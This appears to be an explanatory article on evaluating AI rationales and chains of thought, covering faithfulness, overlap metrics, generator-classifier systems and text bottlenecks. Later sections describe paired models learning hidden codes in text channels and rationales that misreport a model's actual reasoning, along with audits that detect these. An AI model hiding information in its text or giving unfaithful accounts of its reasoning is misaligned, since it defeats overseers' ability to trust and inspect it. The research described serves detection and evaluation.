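# Judging Whether an AI's Written Rationale Is Useful: Task Accuracy, Human Inspection and Error Diagnosis

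## What an intermediate rationale is and what makes one useful

An intermediate rationale is text that an AI model writes before answering a question, or alongside the answer to support it. It can be a few words, a sentence or a long chain of thought, which reasons step by step before the final answer. People read rationales to check answers, other models take them as extra input, and developers search them for the causes of mistakes. A fluent rationale can be useless for all three purposes, so researchers have had to develop ways of judging rationales.

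An example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The gold label, the answer recorded as correct in the dataset, is "have fun". In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers why the recorded answers were the most appropriate. For this question, a worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

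The answer alone shows only a correct choice from three options, which guessing would produce a third of the time. The worker's sentence adds a claim about the world that connects the question to the answer, and a reader can dispute that claim or try it on another question. However, the sentence gives no reason for rejecting "indigestion", which people may well get from a hamburger but do not aim for.

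### Free text and highlighted words

The same workers also marked the words in each question that justified the answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human explanations, calls such a selection a highlight. A highlight should be short and sufficient, meaning that the marked words support the prediction without the rest of the input. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, with all the supporting evidence marked. If a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste more words on it, the two quoted words are sufficient for the label "negative", but a comprehensive highlight also includes the refusal.

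Highlights work when the input text contains the evidence for the label. The hamburger question contains nothing about enjoyment, so no choice of words from it can state the link between eating with friends and having fun. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out that the words highlighted in this question lack at least one step of reasoning, which the free-text sentence supplies. Highlights also fail when a label depends on something being absent. A comment that contains no personal attack has no words to mark as the reason for the label "no attack".

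Free text is more flexible than a highlight but harder to check. A researcher can check a highlight by deleting the marked words from the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that free text can't be deleted this way because it was never part of the input. Whether the text could have affected the answer depends on how the system produces them both.

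### Three ways to produce an answer and a rationale

Let $x$ be the input, $z$ the rationale and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. In Sun's notation, a system that explains and then predicts works as follows:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

A model, the generator, writes a rationale from the question, and a classifier then picks an answer given the rationale. Rajani and colleagues built their main system this way. They trained a language model to complete a sentence beginning "commonsense says", which followed the question and its answer choices. They then passed the resulting sentence, along with the question, to a separate answering model.

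An answering model that sees the question can ignore the rationale. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) prevented this by hiding the question from the model. The rationale must then contain all the information needed to answer, and even a good one may not. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park", so the rationale alone doesn't settle which answer is right. The hamburger sentence has a milder form of this problem, since it answers a question that the classifier would no longer see.

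The opposite order is to predict and then explain:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

In the answer-first order, the language model in the hamburger case continues a prompt that ends "have fun because". The answer is already in place when the writing begins, so the text cannot have contributed to it. Rajani and colleagues therefore called this rationalization and kept the word "reasoning" for the explain-first order. An advantage of the answer-first order is that the model is given the answer it has to support. Wiegreffe and colleagues repeat the objection that a model explaining first must implicitly predict an answer before it can justify one, and that it may not have been trained to do that well.

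In the third arrangement a single model produces both, drawing the pair from one distribution $p(z, \hat{y} \mid x)$. Training usually minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

An answer and a rationale from the same model do not necessarily have the same grounds. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large enough network could learn to answer well and to imitate human rationales well without using common information for the two. The categories also overlap in practice. One system in *e-SNLI* trains a single network on both losses, but its explanation starts from the label, so it still predicts first. A joint distribution over answers and rationales can be factored in either order, but the order of writing determines which one can influence the other, because an ordinary language model produces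 each word from the words before it.

In a modern chain of thought, a single model writes its explanation before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras to get $25 + 144 = 169$, takes the root to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Each line is available as input when the model writes the next one.

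Rajani and colleagues trained their generator to imitate what people had written, whereas chains of thought began as a prompting technique. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how they became a training method. Developers first trained on chains that ended in correct answers, then moved to reinforcement learning at a much larger scale, with rewards that depend largely on the final answer. Such rewards put little direct pressure on the text to be accurate. Writing the rationale before the answer has also spread beyond text-only models. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier systems for explaining answers about images mostly answered first, but large recent ones tend to write the rationale first.

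But a model may settle on its answer before it finishes writing its rationale. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut a chain of thought off after each sentence and forced the model to answer at once. On most queries, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, gave the same answer at every cutoff. This does not prove that the reasoning was useless, since working through a problem can confirm a first guess. Still, a chain that looks like explain-then-predict may sometimes be predict-then-explain, with the answer chosen early but written last.

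### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Researchers therefore distinguish how a rationale looks from how it relates to the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether the explanation helps its reader reach some goal. Unlike plausibility and faithfulness, it is defined only for a specified reader and goal.

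Suppose a model trained on badly shuffled data has learned to choose whichever option comes first. When "have fun" is listed first in the hamburger question, the model chooses it and writes that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. When "indigestion" is moved to the front, the model picks that instead and writes about greasy food and the stomach. The first rationale was plausible but unfaithful. It did no harm to someone who only wanted the answer to that one question, but it would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to rely on the model for the next hundred. The faithful rationale would have been "this option came first", which doesn't explain why people eat with friends but would be far more useful to an engineer.

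A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights misreport what the model relied on. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Nor is a reader's opinion of the text, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not have needed the explanation.

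Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions. The steps must matter to the answer, so that replacing a step with its negation makes a difference. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning. This condition fails if the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies 32 without mentioning its source. The account must be complete, which means including every critical cause but not every internal computation. The last condition, soundness, requires correct reasoning, but they qualify it because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Someone looking for errors needs an accurate report of bad reasoning, so soundness is better kept separate from faithfulness.

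*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that work on hallucination often uses "faithful" in a different sense, to describe output that sticks to the user's input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured in degrees, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than treated as all or nothing. They reason that any explanation short enough to read loses information about the model, so a critic who looks hard enough can always find a counterexample.

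People often confuse these properties. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 217 of them contained a method or safety argument that depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation.

### Why matching a human's words is a poor test

The cheapest way to score a rationale is to compare it with one that a person wrote. For years the usual tool was BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It finds the share of the candidate's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the reference. With those shares as $p_1$ to $p_4$ and $B$ as a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference, the score is

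$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Changing "good time" to "bad time" in the worker's hamburger sentence turns it into evidence against the correct answer, but the altered sentence still scores about 75 out of 100 with the original as the reference. The paraphrase "Friends get together over food to enjoy themselves" scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

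Two valid rationales for the same answer can differ in substance as well as in wording. Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, a benchmark of explanations for answers about images, give the question "Is the girl happy?" with the answer "Yes". One person might cite the big smile on her face and another the goal her team has just scored. Both are right, but each would score poorly if compared with the other. Conversely, a rationale with a small factual error can score well. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), which covers explanations of software behaviour, found that overlap measures penalised valid paraphrases and failed to distinguish a file limit of 50MB from one of 500MB.

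Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each of their test items. Scored against the first two, the third human explanation got a BLEU of 22.51, and their model's explanations got 22.40. They then graded explanations by hand. The model had labelled 80 of the first 100 test items correctly, and its explanations for those 80 earned only about 35% of the available credit for correctness, while the error rate in a sample of the human explanations was just under 10%. The BLEU scores reflected almost none of this gap, and the researchers dropped the metric in favour of human grading.

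Collecting several references per question reduces the problem of paraphrase, and so does asking a language model to compare meanings, the remedy in *From Issues to Insights*. Neither answers the objection in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) that human references support the gold label, while the model may have given a different answer. If the model chose "indigestion", an accurate rationale might say that hamburgers are heavy on the stomach. BLEU would give a higher score to a sentence about having a good time, which misdescribes the model's choice. Even a perfect judge of similarity would make this mistake, because similarity to a human's reason doesn't measure how well a rationale explains the model's answer.

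### Three tests and the questions they answer

The alternatives put the rationale to work. One gives it to another model and asks whether that model does better with it than without. In the simplest version the score is a difference in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(x, z) - \text{accuracy}(x)$$

If the second model has to predict the gold label, its accuracy measures whether the rationale carries information that helps solve the problem. If it acts as a simulator and has to predict the first model's answer, right or wrong, its accuracy measures simulatability, or whether the rationale makes the first model predictable. In either case, a rationale can score well by revealing the answer, which is called label leakage.

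A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that a person could understand the text. Two models trained together can end up using words in senses of their own. Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, had to guard against this when they built a generator whose few words of text feed a classifier. Human inspection tests whether people can follow the rationale and whether they can use it, and these need different experiments. Annotators for *e-ViL* first answered the question themselves and then rated whether the explanation justified the answer, on a four-step scale from "no" to "yes", which measures plausibility. To measure usefulness, an experimenter has to give people a task, such as spotting the model's wrong answers, and compare their performance with and without the text.

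Error diagnosis means using a rationale to find out why an answer is wrong. If a model gives the triangle's perimeter as 31 cm and its chain of thought contains the line $25 + 144 = 196$, the bad sum seems to explain the error, because it makes the third side 14 cm. This diagnosis holds only if the model's answer actually depended on that line. Barez and colleagues describe chains in which a model miscalculates the third side as 16 but later adds 13 without comment, so the visible error did not determine the result. A rationale can also show that an answer does not reflect what the model knows, as when the model writes that friends eat together for a good time but then picks "indigestion".

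## A model that answers through text: the generator and the classifier

Latcinnik and Berant ran all three tests on one system. They wanted to know what knowledge a language model uses to answer a commonsense question. This is hard to see in an end-to-end model, which turns the question and the options directly into scores, so they split the job between two models. The generator reads the question, without the answer options, and writes a few words called a hypothesis. The classifier reads the question, the hypothesis and the options, and picks an answer. For a question about what people do when they don't understand something, where the correct answer was "ask questions", one version of the generator wrote "questions question study ask think".

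### Learning to write from right and wrong answers

Unlike Rajani and colleagues, Latcinnik and Berant gave their generator no human-written examples to imitate, only the gold labels. With $x$ as the question, $z$ as the hypothesis and $a^*$ as the correct answer, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{gen}}(z \mid x)}\left[\log p_{\text{QA}}(a^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

A hypothesis is good, by this measure, if it makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer.

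That signal is hard to pass back to the generator. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a slight change in each of the network's numbers would alter the final score. Suppose the generator gives "party" a probability of 0.40 and "dinner" 0.35, and writes "party". If the probability of "party" rises to 0.41, the generator still writes "party" and the classifier's score stays the same, so the gradient is zero and the generator learns nothing.

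The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator gets around this. It adds a random number $g_w$, drawn from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of every word $w$ in the vocabulary. Taking the word with the highest total is then equivalent to drawing a word at random with the right probabilities. Choosing the highest is still all or nothing, so the method also computes a smooth version of the choice:

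$$y_w = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_w + g_w)/\tau\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\right)}$$

The result is a blend, perhaps 70% "party" and 20% "dinner", which shifts a little whenever the probabilities do. The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the blend comes to a single word. The finished system has to write whole words that people can read, so in the forward pass, when the system computes its answer, the classifier receives only the winning word. In the backward pass, the gradients are computed as if the classifier had received the blend, so they are only approximate.

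Latcinnik and Berant tested this on a toy task of 7,625 questions such as "What is a dog?". The generator had to produce one word, and the answer options were six categories, including "mammal" and "fish". The full method reached 84.0% accuracy, against 86.5% for an end-to-end model. Training on blends of words instead of whole words cut accuracy to 61.0%. Leaving out the Gumbel noise but keeping whole words gave 84.7%, so the straight-through step accounted for nearly all the benefit.

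### Keeping the words in use and in English

Gradients pass back to the generator through the words it writes, so the two models must share a vocabulary. Latcinnik and Berant used the same pretrained language model for both. The classifier therefore starts with the same pretrained knowledge as the generator and can easily ignore the hypothesis.

A classifier that uses the hypothesis may still use it in the wrong way, because the training objective does not require words to keep their English meanings. The generator could learn to write "banana" for questions about places and "Tuesday" for questions about feelings, and the classifier could learn to decode this. Accuracy would rise, but a human reader would be misled. Such a code is harder to notice than an ignored hypothesis because the text does influence the answer.

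The main remedy was a second, much simpler classifier that never sees the question. It compares the hypothesis with each answer option $a_i$ by averaging the dot products between their word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|z|\,|a_i|} \sum_{j=1}^{|z|} \sum_{k=1}^{|a_i|} e_{z_j} \cdot e_{a_{i,k}}$$

Here $|z|$ and $|a_i|$ are the numbers of words in the hypothesis and the option. Suppose the hypothesis for the hamburger question is "party enjoy", with invented dot products. If "party" scores 0 with "have" and 4 with "fun", and "enjoy" scores 1 and 5, the option "have fun" gets $(0+4+1+5)/4 = 2.5$. If the two words score 0 and −1 with "indigestion", that option gets −0.5, so "have fun" scores higher. The measure is crude, because the uninformative word "have" lowers the right answer's score from the 4.5 that "fun" would get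 alone.

Because this similarity classifier relies only on the hypothesis, the generator must write words that are close to the right answer. Latcinnik and Berant trained with this classifier alone at first, then with the stronger classifier as well, adding the two classifiers' log-probabilities of the correct answer. The similarity score ignores word order, and the correct answer scores highest when the generator repeats its single best-matching word. This led to hypotheses such as "shelf shelf shelf", with a repetition rate of 63% for three-word hypotheses and 78% for five-word ones. The method also rewards guesses at the answer, so most hypotheses name a possible answer without giving a reason for it.

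The similarity classifier can't rule out private codes either, since training can change the embeddings themselves. Latcinnik and Berant therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. At each word, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generator's probabilities and the original model's:

$$D(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{NL}}) = \sum_w p_{\text{gen}}(w) \log \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(w)}{p_{\text{NL}}(w)}$$

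The drift penalty is zero when the generator and the original model agree, and it grows as the generator gives higher probability to words that are unlikely under the original model. A second penalty applies when the generator gives high probability to words already in the hypothesis. When only the similarity classifier chose answers, the two penalties together cut repetition in five-word hypotheses from 78% to 14%, but also lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 50.7%. The researchers were surprised that the drift penalty did not produce more coherent phrases.

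The best results came from having the generator output separate words instead of a phrase. In this variant, the generator takes one step and outputs its three or five most probable next words, which are always distinct. The three-word version scored 58.0% with the similarity classifier alone. A comparable model that passed a vector of numbers instead of words scored 63.7%, so using words lowered the score by about six points.

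### Accuracy with the words and without them

With the stronger classifier added, the system nearly matched the end-to-end model. Latcinnik and Berant then blanked out the hypothesis at test time, without retraining, to see whether the classifier had been using it.

| Training set-up | Accuracy with hypothesis | Accuracy with hypothesis blanked |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model, no hypothesis | – | 71.0 |
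| No similarity classifier | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Three words, both penalties | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Five most probable words | 70.9 | 60.7 |
| Separately trained generator, up to 30 words | 66.7 | 48.4 |

Without the similarity classifier, blanking changed nothing, and the hypotheses were meaningless. A developer who looked only at the 70.0% accuracy would have thought the system worked and explained itself. With the five-word lists, accuracy fell by ten points.

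That fall measures how much the trained classifier depends on the text, not how much the text improves accuracy, because the end-to-end model reached 71.0% without any text. Some of the fall may also come from the blank input, which was absent from the classifier's training. The classifier depended most on the text in the bottom row, where the generator was trained separately to write out the correct answer, yet that system was over four points less accurate than the end-to-end model.

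The generated words helped the classifier on some questions and misled it on others. For "what are you using if there are speakers strapped on your ears?", the three-word version wrote "radio headphones music" and the classifier chose "headphones". With the words blanked, it chose "conference". For a question about what happens to a dog before someone puts up posters of it, the hypothesis "tame trained clean" led the classifier to choose "trained", but with the words blanked it chose the correct answer, "get lost". For a question about an aristocratic fox hunter's home, the hypothesis was a sensible "England France London", but the gold label was "new hampshire".

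### Ratings and error analysis

For the human test, six graduate students rated hypotheses from four versions of the generator on the same 50 questions. Three students judged each hypothesis as reasonable (1 point), somewhat reasonable (half a point) or not reasonable (0). The five-word lists averaged 0.74 and the three-word hypotheses with both penalties averaged 0.72, too small a difference to rank them on 50 questions. Latcinnik and Berant considered the texts of up to 30 words more natural, although one reads "obsess, and obsess over." These longer texts averaged only 0.55.

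The ratings show that people could connect the words with the question, which is evidence that the generator and classifier weren't using them as a private code. But a list of five related words has five chances to include a sensible one, while a single odd phrase can make a whole sentence seem wrong. The students also judged only whether the words were plausible, and weren't asked to use them to predict the model's answer or catch its mistakes.

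For the error analysis, Latcinnik and Berant sorted the questions by which of the two classifiers had answered correctly, then scored samples of the five-word hypotheses themselves on the same scale.

| Which classifier was right | Share of questions | Hypotheses scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 100 | 0.94 |
| Only the stronger one | 22% | 50 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 23% | 51 | 0.21 |

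The gap between 0.94 and 0.21 is far too large to be sampling error, but part of it follows from the design. The similarity classifier is right when the hypothesis is closer to the correct answer than to the other options, and people will usually find such a hypothesis reasonable. The high score is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't "cheat" than it appears to be.

In one of the exceptions, the question asked what a hostess who was good at her job always did with a smile. The generator wrote "dinner eat serve food meals", and the classifier correctly chose "welcome guests". Latcinnik and Berant concluded that the model doesn't distinguish a hostess from a waitress and got the answer right only because the other options were weak. An accuracy score would not have revealed this. But five words are little evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because the classifier is also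 a pretrained language model and may have learned what hostesses do even though the generator's text didn't include it.

When both classifiers failed, the hypotheses suggested two main causes, which together accounted for 54% of the unreasonable hypotheses: the model lacked specific knowledge or misread the question. For a question about which mall store sells jeans at a decent price, it wrote "store mall stores retail shop", which doesn't name a specific store. It misread "Where would you use a folding chair but not store one?" and wrote "cupboard cabinet closet drawer room", a list of places to store one.

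In two-thirds of the cases where only the stronger classifier was right, the error arose because the generator had not seen the options. For "where would you find a monkey in the wild?" it wrote "wild woods bush range forest", a good reply to the question as asked. The options were Thailand, captivity, a barrel, a research laboratory and a zoo. A developer would address such errors by fixing the test question or showing the generator the options, but would need better training data to address missing knowledge.

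The samples are small, and with 50 hypotheses, chance alone could move an average by as much as 0.14 in either direction. The researchers scored the error analysis themselves and don't report hiding from the annotators whether the model had answered correctly. They also didn't test their diagnoses, for example by supplying the missing knowledge and asking the question again. The near-tie with the end-to-end model comes from the development set. On the test set, the five-word system scored 63.5%, but no end-to-end score is reported for comparison. GPT-2 and XLNet, the language models used, date from 2019, so their knowledge gaps are weak evidence about models in 2026. The experimental design remains more useful, especially the comparison between systems with and without the similarity classifier.

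### Classifiers that see only the text

The stronger classifier could always rely on the question instead of the text. Later researchers prevented this with bottlenecks, in which the classifier gets all its information about the input from the text. The idea is older than the question-answering work. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (2018) replaced images with written questions and answers about them, and used the text to detect likely failures. Performance at labelling the images fell by about 5%.

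The strictest form for written inputs reduces the text to a list of named concepts. Text Bottleneck Models, as *ClinStructor* (2025) describes them, use a language model to find concepts such as "service" or "food quality" in reviews. After each round of training, they draw new concepts from the examples they handled worst. A linear predictor makes the final choice by multiplying each concept's score by a weight and adding up the results, so anyone can check the arithmetic. But the method needs several GPT-4 queries for every text, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this confined it to samples of about 250. *Gated Concept Adapters*, by Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), reverses the order, so that the model learns its own numerical concepts and a language model names them afterwards. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that such names can sound plausible even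 when the evidence for them is weak.

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) returned to free text, training a model to write a chain of thought from the question and then predict the answer from the chain alone. The training used reinforcement learning, which samples whole chains and makes the more successful ones more likely, and a penalty for drifting from the original model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1%. A version that could still see the question when answering reached 63.3%. Hiding the question did not reduce accuracy on a set of science questions (79.9% against 78.6%), but it reduced accuracy by 13 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

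For images, the bottleneck is a caption. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, trained a caption writer and a classifier together with the same Gumbel-softmax trick. The captions collapsed unless a penalty kept them close to those of the original caption writer, much as Latcinnik and Berant had feared. Their main classifier also receives the image, so it can ignore the captions. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving the classifier only the captions. A captioning model with fixed weights writes several captions per image, usually five, and a separate text classifier scores each one and averages the results.

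Captions lose visual detail, but how much that matters depends on the task. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) reported that a system of this kind beat standard image classifiers. The caption system of Cagliyan and colleagues scored 93.7% on food photographs, slightly above a concept-based system with access to image features. On flowers, it scored 84.2%, while the concept-based system scored 99.2%. The two systems use different underlying models, so the captions may not account for the whole difference.

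### Whether a text bottleneck can leak

Cagliyan and colleagues call their design leakage-free by construction. In research on bottlenecks, leakage means the classifier receives information that the readable text doesn't appear to convey, which is broader than label leakage. The claim is partly right. The classifier never sees the image, so it cannot answer from the pixels instead of the captions. The captioner's weights are frozen, so training cannot create a code between the two models.

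But a frozen captioner can still recognise what is in the picture. It may name the species of bird, so Cagliyan and colleagues had to add a filter that replaces class and group names with phrases such as "the object". The filter would not catch details that the captioner infers from the species. If the captioner recognises a cardinal, it might mention a red crest because cardinals have one, even if the crest is out of view. The caption would then pass on the captioner's guess at the species while appearing to describe the photograph.

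The classifier is another weak point, because it trains on the captions and can exploit any regularity in them. If the captioner tends to use a stock phrase for one kind of image, the classifier can treat that phrase as evidence for the class, whatever the phrase means. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a similar fault in a model that judges whether sheep are in pain from named facial features. Across twelve test images, the model labelled six noses "extended-V" that annotators had marked "shallow-U". It classed all six sheep as pain-free, and the wrong label pushed it towards that verdict each time. The model had learned some visual cue that goes with healthy sheep and attached the wrong name to it. The sample is tiny, and the model learned its own feature detectors instead of using a frozen captioner, but the example shows that the words passed to a classifier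 can carry information other than their meaning.

None of the experiments in the main text of *Caption Bottleneck Models* measures leakage. The closest is an editing test on the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong. Adding one phrase typical of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy on birds from 41.7% to 55.5%. The classifier clearly responds to the words, but the researchers chose the phrases for their effect on this classifier's predictions, so the test cannot show that it uses them in their ordinary sense.

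Evidence about codes comes from natural language autoencoders, which are also pairs of models joined only by text. A writer turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside a language model, into a description, and a reader tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. With $h$ as the original activation, $\hat{h}$ as the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ as the average activation, the score is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

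A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that some early runs degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. The text was useless to people even though it was all the reader model saw. They fixed this by first training both models on ordinary summaries and by adding a drift penalty like Latcinnik and Berant's. To check for remaining hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so they concluded there was little sign of hidden messages.

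Those checks can find a code that depends on phrasing or word order, but they can miss one made of ordinary false statements. If the writer always uses "mirror" in place of "lamp", a French translation will contain "miroir" and the reader can still decode it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested for such codes with artificial stories and market scenes in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reader relied on particular wording that was false. One code used a detail that the underlying model had not yet processed, so the sentence could not have been describing the activation.

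Dingeto exposed the codes by using an independent reader that had never seen the pair's output. For the details that carried codes, the share of statements that the reader relied on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new reader still relied on true statements, so a weaker reader can't fully explain the drop. These were toy models, so the result doesn't show how common such codes are in large systems. It does refute the general claim that a text-only channel prevents leakage, at least when the two models train together.

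Viteri and colleagues ran a related check on their chains of thought and found that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could also benefit from them. This is good evidence that the chains are not written in a private code, although a chain that states the final answer would help almost any reader. A frozen captioner should be tested the same way, with a reader that has never trained on its captions.

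Text that any reader can use may still be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of a description which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough for the reader to identify the activation, the claim about the model's decision could be wrong without lowering the score. Dingeto's audit of a publicly released autoencoder supports this. The autoencoder's descriptions scored well, but the reader detectably relied on only about 2% of their specific claims. This is a lower bound on actual reliance, because the audit misses some of it.

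More training doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions for 500 rounds and tested the descriptions along the way. After about the first 100 rounds, the descriptions became less informative about how the model was solving mathematics problems and which historical period a text came from, even though the reader's score kept improving. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for a final 50 rounds made the descriptions more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

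## Measuring how much a rationale improves accuracy

Latcinnik and Berant's blanking test measured how much a trained classifier depended on its rationales. To find out whether rationales improve accuracy, researchers usually train one classifier on the question alone and another on the question with the rationale, then compare their accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues use the difference as a rationale quality (RQ) score. If accuracy is 62% without the rationales and 70% with them, RQ is +8 points. A classifier that already gets 91% right without rationales can gain at most nine points, so a small gain on an easy dataset may be worth more than a larger one on a hard dataset.

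### Which answer the classifier has to predict

The classifier's target can be either the gold label or, as in simulatability tests, the generator's answer. The two targets can give opposite results.

Suppose a generator answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and each of its rationales clearly supports the answer it gave. A classifier that sees only the questions gets 70 right and agrees with the generator on 58. When it also sees the rationales, it picks the generator's answer every time.

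| Target | Question alone | With rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Generator's answer | 58 | 100 | +42 |

The same rationales are harmful by one measure and perfect by the other. Someone who wants correct answers should ignore them, but they would be very useful for working out where the generator goes wrong.

Wiegreffe and colleagues chose the gold label because some of their experiments added noise to the model until its output broke down, which left no sensible answer to predict. They acknowledge that, with this choice, a low score can mean either that the rationales are poor or that the model writing them often picks the wrong answer. To check the automatic score, one researcher judged 60 examples from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with it 82.5% of the time.

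### CoS-E and CAGE

Rajani and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison in 2019. They called their collection of human rationales Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E) and their generator-and-classifier system Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE). The generator was GPT, OpenAI's first language model of that name, and the classifier was Google's BERT. These are the results on 950 validation questions with three options each:

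| Rationales in training | Rationales at test time | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.8 |
| Human | None | 65.5 |
| Generated | Generated | 72.6 |
| Human | Human | 89.8 |

Using human rationales only in training added 1.7 points, or about 16 questions. The 89.8% is not a realistic target, because the people who wrote the rationales could see the correct answer, and 58% of the rationales contain it. Rajani and colleagues presented the figure only as an upper bound. When they used only the rationales that shared no word with any option, accuracy was 67.6%, which is still above the baseline but without most of the 26-point gain.

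The generator was not given the correct answer at test time, so its gain of almost nine points is more impressive. But CAGE combines two pretrained language models, while the baseline has only one. Some of the gain may come from the extra knowledge in GPT, which might have helped just as much if GPT had passed on its highest-ranked answer instead of a rationale.

The gain also did not carry over to a harder version of the dataset with five options per question, where CAGE scored 55.7% on the test set and BERT alone scored 56.7%. In many of the errors, the rationale contained the right answer but BERT did not use it. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, the rationale gave a dresser drawer as the only place, but BERT still chose another option.

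Rajani and colleagues also showed people 400 rationales without the questions and asked them to guess the answer. With generated rationales, people picked the same answer as the model 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. Human-written rationales raised the figure to only 52%. BERT, also without the question, reached 84.5% on human-written rationales, but it had thousands of training examples from which to learn how the crowd workers tended to write. The people guessing had no such examples, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how much an ordinary reader would get from the same text.

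### Why a bad rationale can be worse than none

Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a newer language model. They scored human rationales and rationales from two generators. One generator produced an answer along with its rationale, and the other wrote its rationale from only the question and options and was never trained on the labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy, question alone | RQ, human | RQ, generated with an answer | RQ, generated without an answer |
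|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0 | +7.8 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.2 | +21.3 | −6.2 | −12.1 |
| CoS-E, five options | 61.8 | +19.1 | −6.1 | −12.8 |

The scores can be negative, even though the classifier still has the question and could ignore a bad rationale, because it was trained on human rationales. People wrote those to support the correct answer, so following them almost always led to that answer. Given a generated rationale about hamburgers being heavy on the stomach, the classifier may switch to "indigestion" on a question it would otherwise have got right.

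The accuracy figures fit this account. On the five-option questions, the generator that also gave answers was right 55.6% of the time, and the classifier that read its rationales was right 55.7%. On the three-option questions, the figures were 64.8% and 63.0%. Similar totals don't prove that the two models chose the same answers, but we would expect them if the classifier mostly adopted the generator's choice. If so, RQ largely measures whether the generator is better at the task than the classifier. The rationales written without an answer did even worse, which fits the objection that such a generator has to guess what to support.

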